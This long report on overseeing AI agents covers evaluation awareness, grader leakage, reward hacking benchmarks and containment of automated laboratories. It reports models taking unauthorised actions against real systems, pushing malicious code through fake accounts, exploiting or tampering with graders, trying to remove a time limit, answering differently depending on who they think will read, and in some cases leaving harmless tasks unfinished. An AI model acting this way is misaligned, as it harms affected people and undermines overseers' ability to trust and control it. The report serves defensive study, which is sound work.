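|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Yes, at length | 31% | 66% | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No systematic tests | 1% | 79% | A label saying the host was live (original route only) |
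| Claude Opus 4.7 | No, it accepted that the target was real | Not measured | Not measured | An operator's prohibition |

The percentages for the research model cover only its period of testing, while those for Mythos 5 cover its whole run, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between the two models. Language models did much of the grading, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

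METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. The initial agreement, signed by 9 September, ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so the evidence still comes from the company that built the models. Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for a report on these incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) is about an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a risk report from August.

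### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic later built simulated versions of the exercises to compare its models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described its surroundings as fake in some way. This time the description was correct, so the results cannot show what the newer models would do to a system they believed was real.

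The same difficulty affects a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Those models may have had better training, or they may have detected the evaluation.

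Evaluators can measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a test unprompted, or by asking it to tell tests from real use. Souly and colleagues at AISI did both with models acting as assistants in AI research. When the models could reason before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test in 36.3 percent of cases and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 percent.

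To make their tests more realistic, the researchers copied the tools and message formats of a real coding assistant. They gave models pairs of records, one from real use and one from the simulation, and asked which was the test. When both records showed ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62 percent of the time, and most did no better than guessing. But the models could still pick out scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, so copying the tools is not enough if the task itself looks like a test.

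*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examined whether suspicion correlates with safer behaviour. The November study gave six models eleven tasks in which an innocent-sounding instruction would cause harm, such as pouring bleach into a beaker of acid waste. Each task came in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Models acted unsafely in 14 percent of the imagined-robot chats and 47 percent of the runs with the arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase.

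Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19 percent of the single-answer runs and 6 percent of the runs where they acted step by step. Overall, they acted unsafely in 29 percent of runs with suspicion and 38 percent of runs without it. Nearly all the suspicion came from three models:

| Model | Runs with suspicion | Unsafe with suspicion | Unsafe without suspicion | Difference expected from the settings alone |
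|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 24% | 39% | 10 points |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 25% | 38% | 8 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8% | 57% | 63% | 7 points |

DeepSeek and Kimi suspected tests most often in the imagined-robot chats, where they also acted most safely for other reasons. The link between suspicion and safety is therefore confounded in the same way as in the hospital records. This makes it harder to tell whether suspicion makes models careful, and tests therefore make them look safer than they are, a possibility Alt raises. The last column estimates the size of the confounding from Alt's counts, assuming that suspicion makes no difference within any one setting. The settings alone would then account for about two-thirds of the difference for DeepSeek and Kimi, and all of it for Qwen.

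Suspicion does not always lead to caution either. In one run, DeepSeek recognised that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine gas, and suspected it was in a test where it might be expected to refuse. It then wrongly decided that it was probably expected to pour, and did so.

The absence of visible suspicion is also weak evidence that an agent suspects nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 showed no suspicion in 603 dangerous runs, but Alt could read only summaries of its reasoning, and the two GPT models rarely returned any reasoning.

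### Setting up the agent's surroundings

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems the model could attack. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to list the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Such a list would have helped Opus 4.7, which responded much more to whether an action was permitted than to whether its surroundings were real.

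A written limit can lose its effect as an agent works. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it read before acting, but in 40 percent when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. An overseer could therefore have the surrounding program repeat the limits before each consequential action, and should block forbidden connections at the network level.

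Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the internet turns out to be accessible, the claim is false and gives the agent a reason to doubt what it sees, but the instruction still applies. This phrasing also eases the conflict between honesty and realistic testing. An evaluator need not announce that a run is a test, but should not tell the agent anything false about what it can reach.

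The agent also needs a way to stop or ask for help, and someone should test the stop command before the run. The evaluator should check that the task is still possible, since both the research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 searched elsewhere after losing their targets. Giving the agent a safe way to finish helps too. The models in Alt's step-by-step runs acted unsafely 25 percent of the time when the scene offered one, compared with 40 percent on the same tasks when it didn't.

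An agent that asks must also get a proper answer. In 74 percent of the cases where Alt's models first refused and later gave in, they did so after the operator simply said that it would be fine, without mentioning the danger. An operator who cannot name the hazard has probably not understood the question, and Alt suggests that a valid override might have to acknowledge the specific hazard.

Stopping has a downside, because some agents stop too readily. The two GPT models that Alt tested left between 19 and 28 percent of harmless tasks unfinished. Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it trained Mythos 5. It had some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked the way, but it didn't use them for the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these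 tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Above all, an overseer should not rely on the agent to determine whether a system is real. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed they were in a simulation, basing this on their reasoning. In September, it said it was no longer confident of that. When researchers described the question as a private note, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers, about twice as often as otherwise. Its statements therefore depended partly on who it thought would read them. Its reasoning also led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated.

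Asking a person whether the surroundings are real is not enough, because in these incidents neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the internet was open. Somebody has to check the connection before each run, and a monitor outside the agent should end the run if the agent unexpectedly reaches the internet. During the run, the agent can treat every system as real and off limits unless its instructions name it. This rule hardly limits the agent in an exercise, because the organisers can list every target in advance.

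## Limiting what an agent can learn about its grader

An overseer can disconnect an agent from the internet, but an agent that is supposed to improve its work usually needs some feedback from its grader. Each time it submits work, sees the score and tries again, it is running an experiment on the grader, intentionally or not. It may learn how to do the job better, or only what this particular grader rewards.

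### Counting the answers

Suppose an agent is writing a program that sorts customer complaints into urgent and not urgent. The grader runs each version on a hidden set of complaints and returns a score, so the agent can learn something about the hidden set from each submission.

If the grader can return m different answers, each answer reveals at most log₂ m bits, the highest entropy that m possible results can have. These limits add up over successive submissions, and *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) calls the total the leakage. Fifty pass-or-fail answers therefore reveal at most 50 bits. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values and reveals at most 6.66 bits, so fifty scores reveal at most 333 bits.

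The agent usually learns less than this, because it can partly predict its scores. But the limit holds only if the agent receives nothing except the score. A 100-character error message could in principle carry more than 600 bits, nearly twice as much as the fifty scores. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes several problems with reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. One was feedback that exposed reference answers or the names of hidden tests. Its remedy is to report only correctness, the score and counts.

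Some bits also matter much more than others. If the grader passes an empty file, a single "pass" reveals the flaw. Limiting the number of bits helps prevent an agent from gradually learning how a sound grader works, but it can't make up for a flawed grader.

### Honest agents overfit too

An agent can get a misleading score without trying to cheat. Suppose it writes 50 versions of the program, each of which would sort 80 percent of all complaints correctly, and the hidden set has 400 complaints. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will score about 84.5 percent by luck. The agent will submit that version, although it is no better than the others.

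The problem gets worse when each version builds on earlier scores. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who predicts a label from 10,000 attributes. They assigned the labels at random, so no method could be right more than half the time. The analyst followed a common procedure, keeping attributes that correlated with the label in both the training and test data. A model using 500 of these attributes scored over 63 percent on the test data, but only about 50 percent on fresh data. It had overfitted, meaning it had picked up accidental features of the test data.

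The number of bits limits how far this can go. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from a submission chosen before anyone has used the test, which has some small probability β of getting a badly misleading score. After k bits of feedback, there are at most 2ᵏ different histories the agent could have seen, and so at most 2ᵏ final submissions it could have arrived at. The probability that its final score is badly misleading is therefore at most

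2ᵏ × β

For a test with N independent items, the probability that a fixed submission scores more than t above its true accuracy is at most e^(−2t²N). Combining the two formulas shows how large a test has to be to guarantee, with 95 percent probability, that the final score is no more than 5 percentage points too high:

| Feedback before the final submission | Maximum bits | Test items needed |
|---|---|---|
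| None | 0 | 600 |
| 10 pass-or-fail answers | 10 | 2,000 |
| 50 pass-or-fail answers | 50 | 7,500 |
| 50 scores from 0 to 100 | 333 | 47,000 |

A smaller test is often enough, because these figures assume the worst possible use of the feedback. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks have largely carried over to new tests. It also covers research agents based on Claude, which normally received only yes-or-no feedback on their models. Giving the same agents access to the validation data could make them overfit.

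Agents that can check their work freely often overestimate it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents practice cases for long engineering tasks and then graded the results on hidden cases. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases, but the agents had expected a drop of only 5.5 points. One agent was asked to speed up a programming-language interpreter and instead found shortcuts for the practice programs. Not all of the 18 points come from overfitting, since some hidden cases differed from the practice cases by design. The gap was 10.6 points where the researchers drew both kinds of cases in the same way.

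### Learning the standard or learning the test

Agents should learn some things about how people will judge their work. An agent learns the standard when it asks a manager whether a complaint about a late refund counts as urgent. If it discovers that the grader marks every complaint containing an exclamation mark as urgent, it has learned a quirk of the measurement instead. A rough test is whether the knowledge would still help if a different competent grader judged the same work.

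In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes as the reward. They separately scored each program on a complete set. In their main experiment, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent and then fell to 12 percent.

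Before the models began exploiting the tests regularly, they became better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting what the incomplete tests would accept, and then at reasoning about loopholes. Beigi and colleagues point out that a model can use this knowledge to satisfy both the tests and the task, or to satisfy the tests alone. When they switched to a reward based on the complete tests, visible exploits became rare but the ability remained, and exploitation quickly returned when they restored the old reward. Limiting an agent to fifty submissions after deployment will not remove what it learned about graders from thousands of scored attempts in training.

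Limiting feedback can also obstruct legitimate learning, because the agent can't tell from a bare "fail" what was wrong. One solution is to let the agent ask questions of a person who knows the standard but has never seen the hidden set. That person's answers cannot reveal anything about the particular complaints in the set, so the agent can ask as many questions as it likes. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes a similar separation for students. They may use AI as much as they like between submissions, but each gets the same limited number of queries to a grading server. The server never reveals the hidden inputs or the errors on individual cases.

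### How often agents exploit what they find

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, May 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs, rebuilding datasets and speeding up programs. The instructions did not mention the weaknesses in the grading, but the agents found them during ordinary exploration of their files. One agent found a file of precomputed answers that the task description had not mentioned, and copied from it. Looking through a folder did not by itself count as an exploit.

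The share of runs in which a model exploited the grading ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning, did so in 0.6 percent of runs. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

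When Thaman made the tasks require more honest work but left the same weaknesses in place, every model exploited them more often. The exploit rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Even the two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks had a few on the harder ones, although those increases were too small to be conclusive for either model alone. An overseer should therefore be careful about relying on a clean record from easy practice tasks.

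OWE-Bench, published in November, found fewer attempts to game the score with more recent models. Fourteen models worked on 26 engineering tasks, with 4 to 18 hours for each. In 38 of the 2,912 trials (1.3 percent), the model tried to raise its score without doing the intended work. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, with attempts in 11 of its 208 trials, seven of them on the same task.

Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the final grading ran separately with a clean copy of the checking code. Attempts to recover hidden answers also failed. Eight of the 38 trials earned some reward, mostly by returning stored examples instead of solving the problem, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero.

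The two studies counted different things. Thaman used automatic rules that flagged actions such as reading certain files. Cole and colleagues counted an attempt only if the agent's commands showed its purpose. They checked each attempt by hand and left out eleven borderline cases.

Agents also had more opportunity to exploit the grader in Thaman's standard set-up, which left grading scripts and related files where they could reach them, as many public benchmarks do, whereas OWE-Bench kept the final grader out of reach. When Thaman secured the set-up, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, close to the rate in OWE-Bench. This explanation has the best evidence of any, because Thaman kept the models and tasks the same.

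Newer models may also have had better training, or may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. But recent models do not always have low rates. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-Marathon, a 2026 benchmark of long software tasks on which agents bypassed the checker in 10.2 percent of runs.

### Defences and what they cost

Putting the grader out of the agent's reach is a good place to start, since a limit on scores means little if the agent can read the answers. Thaman tested four measures separately and together:

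| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes | 5.2% |
| Checks on each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Separate grader with strict rules for what it accepts | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four in place, agents completed 82.8 percent of tasks, not significantly fewer than the 83.2 percent completed without them. The main drawback is the engineering work. Thaman also expects that future models may find subtler weaknesses.

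Developers can look for some of these weaknesses before relying on a grader. OWE-Bench and Incident-Arena had agents try to game each task. Fu and colleagues also checked that a correct solution passed and that doing nothing failed.

Allowing fewer scored submissions reduces leakage directly, but it gives the agent fewer chances to find out which of its ideas work. OWE-Bench gives an idea of how much the agent loses. When an agent made eight attempts at a task, a randomly chosen attempt scored 25.8 points on the hidden cases on average, and the best one scored 38.0. Choosing by the practice cases gave 32.2, so agents that never saw a hidden score could still get about half the benefit of choosing the best attempt.

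The limit has to apply to the combined submissions of all copies of an agent that share results, because ten copies with 50 submissions each can learn as much as one agent with 500. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed to keep a competition's scores accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

Coarser feedback lets an agent submit more often without learning more about its grader. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a scoring method for machine-learning competitions that publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. If the margin is one point and the best score so far is 80, a submission that scores 80.6 still gets 80, while one that scores 81.4 gets 81. Under ordinary scoring, the worst-case error in the published scores grows with the square root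 of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions can double it. The error grows far more slowly with the Ladder.

The drawback is that the agent cannot see small improvements, even real ones. Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the rankings hardly changed. Most differences between neighbouring entries were too small to be statistically significant anyway.

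Dwork and colleagues propose another method, which compares the agent's score on its own training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the method reports only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with random noise added. It stops responding after a set number of these noisy answers. In their simulation with random labels, this prevented the false 63 percent result. For agents that repeatedly modify themselves, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method that returns only a decision on each change and sets the standard of proof to allow for every possible history of decisions.

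Detailed feedback may also encourage exploits. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, seldom adopted another agent's exploit in their first submission. After the evaluator returned a record of a failed attempt and let the model revise it, some of the revised submissions were exploits. The extra attempts may have mattered as much as the detail in the feedback.

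Fresh hidden tests prevent the agent from using what it learned about the old ones, but somebody has to produce them. A new set of 600 complaints for each of fifty submissions would require 30,000 labelled complaints, four times as many as reusing one large set with pass-or-fail answers. Reserving a single fresh set for the final version, as the competition site Kaggle does, requires far fewer labels, but that set is no longer fresh if the agent sees its result and then revises the program. Fresh complaints also won't expose a flaw in the grader, such as the one about exclamation marks, if the same grader labels them, so a person should check some of the labels.

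For the complaints program, an overseer could let the agent test as often as it likes on complaints with published answers. The grader could then give the agent up to ten pass-or-fail results based on a hidden set of 2,000 complaints, and score the final version once on 600 other complaints.

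## Approving and containing experiments in automated laboratories

An overseer can withhold a hidden test set from an agent, but not the laboratory equipment it needs to run experiments. Each measurement uses instrument time and some of the sample, and a bad command can break a machine. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu and colleagues, University of Toronto, November 2026) describes how the team gave this kind of work to an agent.

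The laboratory was looking for a good way to make an organic dye. People had mixed the starting material with six oxidants at four strengths each. With four controls, this gave 28 samples, all in the wells of one plastic plate. The agent's job was to choose which wells to measure and to interpret the results. For each measurement, called an injection, the instrument draws 0.2 microlitres from a well, separates the liquid into its components, and records their masses and how they absorb light.

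### One approval for a whole campaign

The agent needs no permission to read the project's records, search the literature, analyse data or draft an experiment. It proposed the oxidants and strengths, and chemists reviewed the design before preparing the plate by hand.

A person must approve a campaign before the agent can use the instrument for a series of measurements. The agent drafts the campaign's limits from the researcher's request, and an approval card lists them: the objective, the wells it may measure, how it will score them, the measurement method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. If the researcher clicks "Approve", the agent can submit and interpret measurements one after another without asking again. It can also repeat a failed measurement or end the campaign early. If the researcher clicks "Deny", nothing reaches the instrument.

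Every request from the agent passes through two programs before it reaches the instrument. The first compares the request with the approved limits. The second, on the instrument's own computer, checks that the method is on an approved list and that the instrument is free. The agent cannot approve its own campaign, delete records or edit the history of its actions.

The researcher has three ways to intervene after that:

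| Control | What it does | What it leaves running | Used in the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution switch | Blocks the agent's next action that would change anything | The current injection | Yes, before the researcher first turned it on |
| Stop | Cancels what the agent is doing at that moment | The current injection | No |
| Emergency stop | Withdraws the agent's permission and refuses new requests until a person releases it | The current injection | No |

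Letting an injection finish is harmless here, since it takes about seven minutes and uses a tiny drop. In a furnace or a chemical reactor, the process already under way may itself be dangerous, so an emergency stop would also have to cut the power or start the cooling. A laboratory should also test the stop button before relying on it, which Liu and colleagues had not yet done.

### Twelve refusals

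The agent went almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, the longest such stretch in the campaign. In that time it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It found that potassium permanganate worked best, and that the best sample from any other oxidant gave only about 8 percent as much product. A separate analysis of the same measurements with the manufacturer's software also ranked potassium permanganate first, and three organic chemists agreed that the agent had identified the product correctly. The agent also noticed that two samples had probably not been transferred to the plate properly.

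The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Eleven were routine problems. The agent repeated an identical request (three times), asked for a well that was already in the queue (three), tried to create the same campaign again (two), clashed with another session on the instrument (two), and found the queue full (one). In the only case that concerned permission, the agent tried to run an injection before the researcher had turned on the execution switch, and after the refusal it posted the request for the researcher to consider. The trial is therefore good evidence that the checks can handle a cooperative agent's mistakes, but it didn't test what would happen if an agent tried to get around them.

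About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit on injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record without approval. A person wanted this change, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections anyway. But a limit that can be changed without approval doesn't reliably constrain a campaign, so an amendment should need the same approval as the original.

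The limit also didn't cover 12 injections that took place outside the campaign, 11 of which the agent had submitted before the approval. In all, the plate went through 32 injections. If a sample is scarce, it would be safer to set the limit for the sample than for the campaign.

The agent eventually measured every well, so the trial could not test its choices when measurements are limited. Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying the recorded data through a simulated instrument, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent. With one or two injections, it never found the best well. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more, it succeeded in all 14. Eight wells picked at random would include the best one 29 percent of the time, but they did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation.

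A generous injection limit seemed to make the agent less selective. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it tested them in order and reached the best well on its 21st injection, compared with about the seventh under tighter limits. This was only one run, but it suggests that the person who sets the limit on an approval card may be affecting how the agent searches as well as how many injections it can use.

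### Limits that a machine can check

The person who approves a campaign decides what the agent may do, but may not realise that a permitted step is physically dangerous. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". Other designers have put further checks between the agent and the equipment.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, begins by writing the operating limits as formulas. Let x stand for the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of material. Each limit then takes the form

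c(x) ≤ 0

For example, if a reactor must stay below 80 degrees, c(x) is its temperature minus 80. A program can check this limit without understanding the experiment.

A reactor at 79 degrees satisfies the limit even if it is heating so fast that nobody can stop it in time. The framework therefore adds a control barrier function h(x), which measures the remaining safety margin, and restricts how quickly the margin may shrink:

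rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here h is 80 minus the temperature, and γ sets how cautious the controller is. With γ at 0.1 per minute, a reactor at 60 degrees may warm by at most 2 degrees a minute, and one at 75 degrees by at most half a degree a minute. If the agent asks for 3 degrees a minute at 60 degrees, the controller reduces this to 2, the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

This catches commands that would push the equipment past a known limit. It fails if the controller has too little influence over the process. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, for example, no setting will help. *Safe-SDL* therefore also requires a simulation before each operation. In its main example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 degrees, the system rejects the command, and the agent then proposes adding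 the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper describes this as a documented intervention but leaves results from its own deployments to a later version, so it is not yet known how often the framework would catch such a mistake.

Limits also depend on what the sensors can detect. The paper describes an automated synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. Because the system identified its products by mass, it treated the step as a success and continued, ending up with a mixture. No operating limit had been broken. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

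### Rehearsing in a digital twin

Google's VERID system focuses mainly on rehearsing experiments in software. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a digital twin, a software model that stays up to date with the real laboratory. The model tracks the liquid in every well, the position of every plate and the number of clean pipette tips left. Before any set of commands reaches the robot, VERID copies the model and runs the commands on the copy.

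Rehearsing an experiment in the simulator catches attempts to pipette through a closed lid, draw from an empty well or add liquid to a full one. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long. The agent changed its plan to mix the liquid with seven tips and leave the eighth outside the trough.

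That solution caused an error that the simulator missed. Mixing coated the inside of the seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed out into the samples and raised the amount of dye by about 41 percent. The eighth tip had stayed dry and was the only accurate one, but it seemed to be delivering too little compared with the others. The agent worked this out by running its own experiment, in which it mixed with tips two to eight and left the first one dry. The apparent shortfall moved from the eighth tip to the first.

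In another test, dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells, so each dilution step carried forward almost 70 percent of the dye instead of half. The agent detected the wrong results and attributed them to poor mixing. A person found the physical causes by watching a video taken from the side.

A simulator that tracks volumes and positions cannot predict an effect that nobody has built into it. VERID's tests also used only water and food colouring, so they provide little evidence about living cells or toxic chemicals. One of its rules is worth copying anywhere, though. In supervised runs, the operator's approval applied only to the exact script that had passed the simulation, so the agent could not change the script afterwards.

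### Drivers that the agent cannot rewrite

Checks are of little use if the agent can edit them. In *PUDA*, a control system from Singapore (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026), engineers review every driver, the program that turns a command such as "dispense 50 microlitres" into signals for a particular machine. During a run, the agent can combine the available commands in any order but cannot change the drivers' code. Between runs, it may help to improve a driver, but the new version takes effect only after somebody has reviewed it and restarted the machine's software.

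Before a command is sent, PUDA checks that it exists, has all its inputs and keeps each value within the permitted range. This stops an agent from running an invented command or setting a pump to ten times its maximum flow. It also prevents an agent from removing a limit, as the AI research assistant described earlier tried to do with its time limit.

Harmful combinations of commands can get through even when each command is within range. For example, two commands might pour liquids that react violently with each other into the same vessel. Ren and colleagues say that PUDA does not certify chemical safety or guarantee that every possible command is safe. They leave these matters to laboratory procedures, hardware cut-offs and human approval.

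Examining an experiment as a whole can catch conflicts between steps. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, propose that agents write each experiment as a short specification, which software checks against the current state of the laboratory before translating it into commands for the machines. They have tried this in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. Checking first matters because used reagents and contaminated wells can't be recovered. A short specification is also easier for a person to read than pages of instrument code, which should help them understand what they are approving.

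### An experiment can run safely and still be a bad idea

If someone asked an automated laboratory to make a piece of DNA from a dangerous virus, the robot might do it without spilling anything, breaking an instrument or exceeding a temperature limit. The experiment would then pass every check described so far.

AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, is a concrete example of this problem. A user describes a molecular biology experiment in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents searches the literature, selects reagents, designs the procedure, writes the code for the instruments and revises the plan based on the results. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (Jiang, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper, describes the system's largest demonstration, in which it stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly using 11,382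 hardware operations.

That is impressive as operational safety. AutoDNA also runs the generated code in a simulation first, which can catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in the instrument. None of this involves judging the purpose of the experiment.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) recounts the debate that followed. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks told *Nature* that after setting up the operation, a user is out of the loop and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must explicitly authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress. In a *Nature* commentary, James Zou separated the two issues and called for screening proposed experiments before anyone runs them.

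Chen conceded most of what Lucks asked for, but a person who can pause the robots may still not recognise a dangerous sequence. Zou's proposal, which resembles the ethics review of studies on people, addresses that problem more directly.

Turner is careful not to overstate the present danger. People built AutoDNA, prepared its reagents, refilled its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved no living cells or animals, and the paper does not establish that a novice could use the system for dangerous work. Turner recommends screening, access controls, and records of who authorised what. He also wants evaluators to test the complete system, including whether the screening stops a prohibited experiment before it runs.

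Delley and colleagues want a future version of VERID to flag any procedure that makes DNA and send the sequence to a screening service. They warn that AI tools can design working sequences that bear little resemblance to known pathogens. A service that checks only for resemblance may miss these, so it would need to assess what the sequence does.

### Approving each action or the whole campaign

The obvious way for a person to oversee an agent is to have it request approval before every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an August experiment that gives some idea of how well people handle these requests. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other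 seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

People in the first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. People in the third group set their own rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

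| | Every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval, on average | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least, mainly because they left most decisions for later. The difference from the first group remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second did not. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every action. Yan's data are not enough to explain that gap in approvals, partly because the rule writers were asked only about actions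 that their own rules had sent back to them. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked no necessary action, 23 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask".

No real money or data was at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were mild. Thirty of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of them also let it permanently delete an old timesheet. So approving each action is also an unreliable safeguard, even in a session of less than three minutes.

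Reviewing every action also becomes impractical in a laboratory. Participants who did so took about eight seconds per action. At that pace, approving AutoDNA's 11,382 operations would have taken 25 hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. In the Toronto trial, the agent submitted 13 wells during its longest stretch alone, and it would have had to wait for a person before each one.

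When a campaign is approved with the Toronto card, the agent may measure the wells on the card, and the software refuses all others. This resembles writing rules in advance, which did worst in Yan's study, except that the card works like a set of "allow" and "never" rules, whereas most of Yan's participants had put the decision off. Yan did not study laboratories, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that an approval card should contain as few items marked "ask later" as possible.

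With a campaign approval, one mistake on the card affects every step that follows. A sensible compromise is to approve routine work as a campaign and require separate approval for a few steps, such as the first use of a new reagent or anything irreversible. A reviewer who gets three requests a day has time to spend half an hour on each.

*Safe-SDL* would let this arrangement change with experience. It defines six levels of autonomy, from a system that only advises a human operator to a fully independent one, which it considers out of reach at present. A laboratory moves from continuous human monitoring to independent work within set limits after enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds, and drops back automatically after a safety incident. Hundreds may be too few, because 300 operations without an incident are still compatible with a risk of about 1 percent per operation.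 That risk is acceptable if an incident means a spoiled sample, but not an explosion.

### How much autonomy to allow

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control to AI agents. They object to agents that can write and run their own code beyond any limits people have set. They prefer systems that leave a person some control, and cite false alarms of nuclear attack in which people checked the computers' warnings against other evidence.

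The Toronto agent would not count as fully autonomous in this sense, because it cannot change its limits or reach the instrument directly. Liu and colleagues are close to Mitchell's position, arguing that autonomy should come from defining where an agent may act rather than from giving it unrestricted control of the hardware. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) also takes a middle position, and warns that biological experiments can go wrong through silent failures, contamination and mixed-up samples.

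One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that a person is sometimes too slow to intervene. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a technique that heats materials to over 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, where any protection has to be automatic. This is a good argument for automatic safeguards, but the agent doesn't need to set its own limits, because people can still design the safeguards and decide whether to start the process.

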